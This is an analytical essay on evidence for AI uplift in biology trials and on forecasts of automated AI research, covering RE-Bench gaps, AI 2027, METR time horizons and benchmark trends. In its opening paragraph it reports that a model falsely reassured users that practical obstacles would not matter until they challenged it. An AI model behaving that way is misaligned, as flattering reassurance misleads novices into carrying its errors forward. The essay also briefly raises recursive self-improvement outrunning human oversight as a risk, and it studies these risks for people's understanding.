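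Bad advice from a model is hard to separate from poor use of the model, because a wrong answer does damage only if the user accepts it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a mistake or ask a better question, whereas novices often can't. Anthropic saw the same pattern in tests of Mythos 5.1. Until users challenged it, the model tended to reassure them that practical obstacles would not matter, and people who did not know how to challenge it carried its errors forward. The VCT tests whether a model can find the right answer to an expert's question, but a novice would first have to know what to ask.

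The trial was also too small to reliably detect a benefit when so few participants succeeded. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result for the core tasks is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit from AI.

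The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend making trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a fivefold improvement is very unlikely for these models and users. Low power also can't explain why the result fell so far below the forecasters' 27%, because chance would almost never produce only four successes when 21 were expected.

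### Larger gains on paper

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions and tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

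The relative improvement was large, but the scores were still low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices using AI still got most of the answers wrong. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which is evidence that poor use limits the benefit even on tests that involve no laboratory work.

People with more training also benefit, though small trials make it hard to tell how much. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 critical points, where any error would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, significantly better than a group with only the internet. Ten others using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. People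 using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, but in a trial that gave them an extra day. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 when it worked as an agent without the biologists, so they added little.

No protocol was free of critical errors. The biologists averaged 4.3 errors, so they got about 76% of the critical points right. If the points were equally hard and errors were independent, only 0.7% of protocols would be flawless at that rate. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 errors as notable. At 1.8 errors, writers would get 90% of the points right and, on the same assumptions, 15% of protocols would be flawless. For half of protocols to be flawless, writers would need to get about 96% of the points right. As with an AI agent's long tasks, flawless protocols could therefore stay rare while the average number of errors fell steadily, and then become common quite quickly. The calculation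 does not account for errors that real laboratories can find and correct as they go.

In a later exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned defences against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model.

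All of these results concern written work. Anthropic warns that there is a large gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out. Experts are the most likely to carry one out successfully, but a laboratory trial with them would be harder to run than one with novices. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new.

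### Forecasting the next trial

After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat yet, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

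The forecasts look low. About 14 people in the AI group produced the harmless virus, and four of them also assembled the DNA. The other ten were one task short of completing the core sequence, and the models had given a lot of bad advice on that task. If better advice had helped half of them finish it, the success rate would have been about 12%, already above the forecast for 2030. The respondents had been far too optimistic about the 2025 models, and they may have overcorrected by expecting so little from the next ones.

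Repeating the study at the same size could not settle this. In a group of 77, a true rate of 7% would produce about five successes and a rate of 11% about eight. Researchers would need roughly 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 11% from the internet group's 6.6%. Progress on the separate tasks would be easier to detect and would also show whether AI had stopped giving bad advice about the DNA.

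A large improvement would raise the respondents' estimates of the danger, but less than proportionally. If 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks, the median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The experts in the Institute's first study had estimated a slightly higher risk than that if AI matched a top team on the VCT.

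Trials are also too slow to keep up with model releases. A senior author of the study, writing for METR, reports that it took four people more than a year and that four leading models came out while it was running. Finding people able to run it was a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost. The author suggests running a new trial about every six months and using benchmarks in between, and urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

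Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to fill the time between trials more systematically. Researchers would measure uplift as $U$, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, and fit a formula that predicts it from benchmark scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

The coefficients $\beta_i$ describe how much uplift changes with each score. Once developers knew the coefficients, they could estimate a new model's uplift from its scores within days and save the full trials for models that looked dangerous. But estimating the coefficients takes results from many models, and the earlier hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues found had at most ten participants each. The one large laboratory trial let participants switch freely among several models, so it provides roughly a single data point.

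## Automated AI research forecast from benchmarks and remaining gaps

In the biology trial, people still had to do the laboratory work. AI research consists mostly of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, so AI systems may eventually do all of it. That would be hazardous even though the research itself harms nobody. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the concerns that AI's abilities may advance faster than safety research and that people may be unable to oversee work that moves so quickly. Faster research would also lead to other dangerous capabilities sooner, such as those in hacking and biology.

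In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI keeps building better versions of itself and people can't check the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says an extreme version of this may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

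The best-known component forecast of this capability is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supports *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The company would have one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The agents would have to implement experiments but not choose which ones to run, so a superhuman coder is only one component of automated research.

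### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The forecast starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as making AI software run faster. An agent can check its score as it works. On the five tasks Lifland and Jurkovic used, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts.

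They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached that level sometime in 2026. Fitting the curve required a guess at the highest possible score, but changing that guess by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. Their own 80% ranges were wider, running from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

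A model that saturates RE-Bench would still lack several abilities that real research engineering requires. Lifland and Jurkovic listed these gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made separate estimates. The medians were:

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
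| Time horizon | Month-long projects, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague goal, without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected codebases | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on a company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
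| Other gaps | Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the times can be added without merge bias. But a sum of medians doesn't show how uncertain the estimates are. For feedback loops, Lifland's 80% range was 0.8 to 45 months. The distribution he used is skewed, so its mean is about 21 months although its median is six.

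His estimate of that gap shows how much the forecast depends on judgement. He guessed that removing intermediate feedback on RE-Bench would set models back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real tasks are much harder to evaluate, then reduced the result by 50% to 90% because an AI that can complete huge coding projects must already cope with poor feedback. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the ranges, and the answer seemed about right to him.

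If a model saturated RE-Bench in mid-2026 and progress stayed at the 2024 pace, Lifland's medians would put the superhuman coder at the start of 2030. His simulation gave an earlier median, December 2028, because it assumed AI would speed up research along the way. He estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and that the pace would rise gradually towards that level.

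| Median forecast for a superhuman coder (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 revision | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | – | – |

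The coder arrives in 2027 in the scenario. That was one of the most likely single years in every model, but most of the medians were later. Ranges this wide are also hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome before 2050 would fall inside Lifland's range.

### Criticism and correction

The most general objection is that the list of gaps is incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so forecasters keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the original ones. A reply on the same page says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires, but accepts that cases like chess are a reason for caution.

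Lifland and Jurkovic included a row for unknown gaps, which makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. The two smaller shares look low, given that the students who saw a shortened list of car faults gave far too little weight to "all other problems".

*Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that the professional forecasters roughly agreed on when AI would saturate RE-Bench and disagreed mostly about how long the remaining gaps would take to close. FutureSearch's date was later because its estimates for the gaps totaled 32 months more than Lifland's, with the largest difference in feedback loops. FutureSearch was cautious partly because agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. An agent that succeeds by constant checking may do much worse when no score is available.

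Another weakness concerns the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, infinitely many doublings then take

$$D\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10D$$

With his median initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so the length of the task the AI needs to complete has little effect on the forecast date. Starting from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025, models would reach ten years of human work in 37 months and 1,200 years in 41. With a constant doubling time, they would need 73 and 104 months.

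The case for such a curve is that going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day projects. Doublings had also become faster in 2024, but Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that few data points supported this. In May 2025, after outside feedback, Lifland lowered the starting probability of accelerating growth and made that probability rise with the time horizon. He also allowed for diminishing returns to research effort. His changes together moved the median by 15 months, to March 2030.

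In December 2025 he and Jurkovic reported a bug. In their example, the code calculated that AI sped up research 3.06-fold at the halfway point, instead of the correct 1.87-fold. The bug had moved the forecast's median by about nine months, more than the median for any single gap except time horizon.

The AI Futures Project published a new model that month. In May, Lifland had put much more weight on the gaps method because it dealt with each gap explicitly. The new model instead used METR's time horizon to set how capable an AI would have to be to count as an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

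Judgement still had a large effect. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the required time horizon from three years to one. With his doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They added two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, estimates how many times as fast AI makes software engineers and extrapolates the amount by which that number exceeds 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the excess is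 0.5, and after it doubles once they would be twice as fast. This method comes closer to measuring the whole capability directly.

### How much research AI was doing by late 2026

For most of 2026, progress looked slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%.

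In November, METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at the company. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

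METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

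That is a large change to base on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounted for the same 80% of the speedup, its contribution would make progress 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, the assessment measured how fast research was moving, while a list of gaps can only be used to predict it.

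Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

A share of the work is not a speed-up. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

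$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a larger speedup, which is possible because AI also helps with work that people lead and can run projects that nobody would otherwise have time for.

The share's growth is more striking than its level. An S-curve through the February and August figures would reach 90% in early 2027, though two points are a weak basis for a curve, and companies presumably hand over the easiest work first. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If "leading" research is roughly the same as substantially automating it, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold in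 August.

METR's tests of individual models support an intermediate view. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each using a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot was small and had only one task. Because that task had a clear score, the pilot did not test the feedback-loop gap.

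### Forecasting from one overall trend

An alternative to listing gaps is to assume that AI has a single underlying level of ability, extend its trend, and estimate what a model at each level can do. The evidence for a single underlying ability comes from models' benchmark scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of these scores that captures the most variation between models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which this sum, called PC-1, explained about 80% of the variation.

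This strong pattern partly reflects the choice of models. Among children of all ages, shoe sizes and reading scores rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, a table that mixes weak and strong models will show a large common factor even if the best models have different strengths. The factor also covers only the abilities that somebody has tested. Even if it explains 80% of the variance in scores on a test, models' scores will typically differ from the prediction by 0.45 of the standard deviation among models.

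Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of using such trends. Each starts from a model's release date or the computing used to train it. Two methods predict a benchmark score $y$ directly. The other four first predict an overall ability $z$ from the input $x$, and then the score from the ability:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Ability is measured by either PC-1 or an Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The second formula is S-shaped, so the predicted score stays between 0 and 100%.

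For the backtest, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next one, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The typical errors for the best models, averaged over six benchmarks, were:

| Intermediate step | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
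| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Using a measure of overall ability improved the forecasts when the input was the release date. The ranking of the six methods is uncertain, though, because few models in each group set a record. None of the methods forecasts several abilities separately and combines them, so the backtest does not show that a single trend beats a component forecast.

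Pimpale and colleagues then predicted scores for January 2026 from release dates and Elo ratings, because both are public for nearly all leading models. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 87% for agents with highly developed supporting software and 54% for agents with simple supporting software. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%.

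The six-point error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest, and the trend did about as well as a group of forecasters whose median forecast was 88%. But this was not a demanding test, because the best score was already 72% when those forecasters started, and a forecast of no progress would have missed by only nine points.

For the Cybench hacking tasks, the forecast was 66% with highly developed software and 55% with simple software. Epoch AI reports that its forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, so 66% was probably too low as well. That is consistent with Pimpale and colleagues' admission that their method ignored gains from letting models reason longer. The same trend therefore seems to have overestimated progress in one ability and underestimated it in another within a single year.

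The forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73, just above the median person's score after eight hours. It applied only to agents with simple software, so record scores that take the best of several attempts do not show whether it was right.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has become the most widely used single trend. METR measures it on software tasks, usually at a 50% success rate. Its first analysis found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that, with these changes, growth since 2024 was about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months.

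The choice between the two rates matters a lot even over a short period. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Over the 13 months from its release to the end of 2026, a seven-month doubling time would give 18 hours and a four-month doubling time would give 48. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low, because METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR later measured "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

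METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential growth has continued on tasks with checkable answers.

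The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at a four-month doubling time this would move a forecast date by only about five months.

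However, the same proportional increase in task length may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, so some of the rapid growth that followed may have come from models moving through this range, where longer tasks were barely harder.

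The largest uncertainty is how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for this threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years. That is almost 14 doublings, or about four and a half years at the recent pace. His median was six months for real work but ten years on METR's tasks, mostly because those tasks left out difficulties such as poor feedback. Raising the threshold from six months to ten years adds about 19 months at the doubling time he used. This is close to the 17.6 months that his gaps model gives for all the gaps other than time horizon, cost and speed. He still had to judge the gaps when he extended the trend, because he had to include them in the threshold.

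### When one ability lags behind

Tracking the abilities that research needs separately adds little to the overall trend if they all rise together, but a lagging ability can matter a great deal. Suppose AI does 80% of research work 30 times as fast as people but can't help with the rest. By the formula above, research goes 4.4 times as fast. Making the AI ten times faster would raise this only to 4.9. Almost all further gains would have to come from speeding up the remaining 20%.

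In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence that makes such weaknesses visible. *A Definition of AGI* scores ten abilities separately, each worth a tenth of the total. The abilities come from a theory of human intelligence and include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

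A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. The weakest score, long-term memory, was zero both times, so extrapolating it gives no date. A forecast that starts from that score depends instead on whether long-term memory needs a breakthrough or ordinary engineering, and on whether the task requires it. An agent that keeps good notes and rereads them might do research without long-term memory, much as the desert vehicles managed without landmark recognition.

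Erdil (2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*) argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do to some extent and fails for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 list of what AI could do included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming and answering questions. Erdil would start from the human brain instead. He assumes that the computing needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's could lie anywhere between what developers have already spent, at most $10^{30}$ operations, and an upper limit of $10^{45}$ set by evolution. If spending grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of discovering such algorithms by then. He halves this for uncertainty about the model, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing.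 The method can give a probability where there is no trend to extrapolate, but that probability depends almost entirely on the assumed range.

Of the abilities AI research needs, judgement is the most likely to lag. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's overall index of AI ability, so a high score on the common factor was evidently not enough for this work.

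Training methods offer a plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but it was concentrated in those two fields, and Epoch cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Reinforcement learning also creates a problem for proposals to track AI by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers that measure an excellent research tool, but it does not capture what models learn in later stages from reinforcement learning.

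In 2025, Jurkovic estimated how far models' performance on messy tasks, which resemble real work more closely, lags behind their performance on tidy ones. For tasks of under an hour, models had passed the best messy-task score on tidy tasks 15 months earlier. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. If the lag stayed in this range, a forecaster could extend the main trend and add about a year. But if progress has accelerated only on checkable tasks, the lag is growing, and a date from the main trend will be too early by a larger margin each year.

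There is some evidence that research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Repeating this comparison with each new model would show whether judgement is catching up, which the time horizon cannot show.
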